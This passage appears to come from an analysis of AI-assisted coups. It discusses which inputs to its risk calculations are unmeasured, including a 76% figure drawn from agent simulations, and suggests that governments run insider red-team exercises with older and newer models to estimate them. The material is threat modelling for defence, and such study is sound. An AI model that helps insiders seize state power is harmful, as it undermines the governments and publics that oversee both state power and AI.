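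Nobody has measured the inputs to these calculations. The most important is s, the share of struggles that skill settles, and lists of past coups are little help in estimating it because they record who won but not why. The 76% comes from agents on identical networks, so it may be far off for a real ministry and conspirator. No one has estimated how much of a head start an insider's access gives when both sides use AI, or how often the technical and human parts of a coup fail together. The army's loyalty would be much harder to test in an exercise, but governments could estimate some of the other inputs by giving an attacking team of insiders first an older model and then a current one, and by timing how long their own staff take to put a new model to use.
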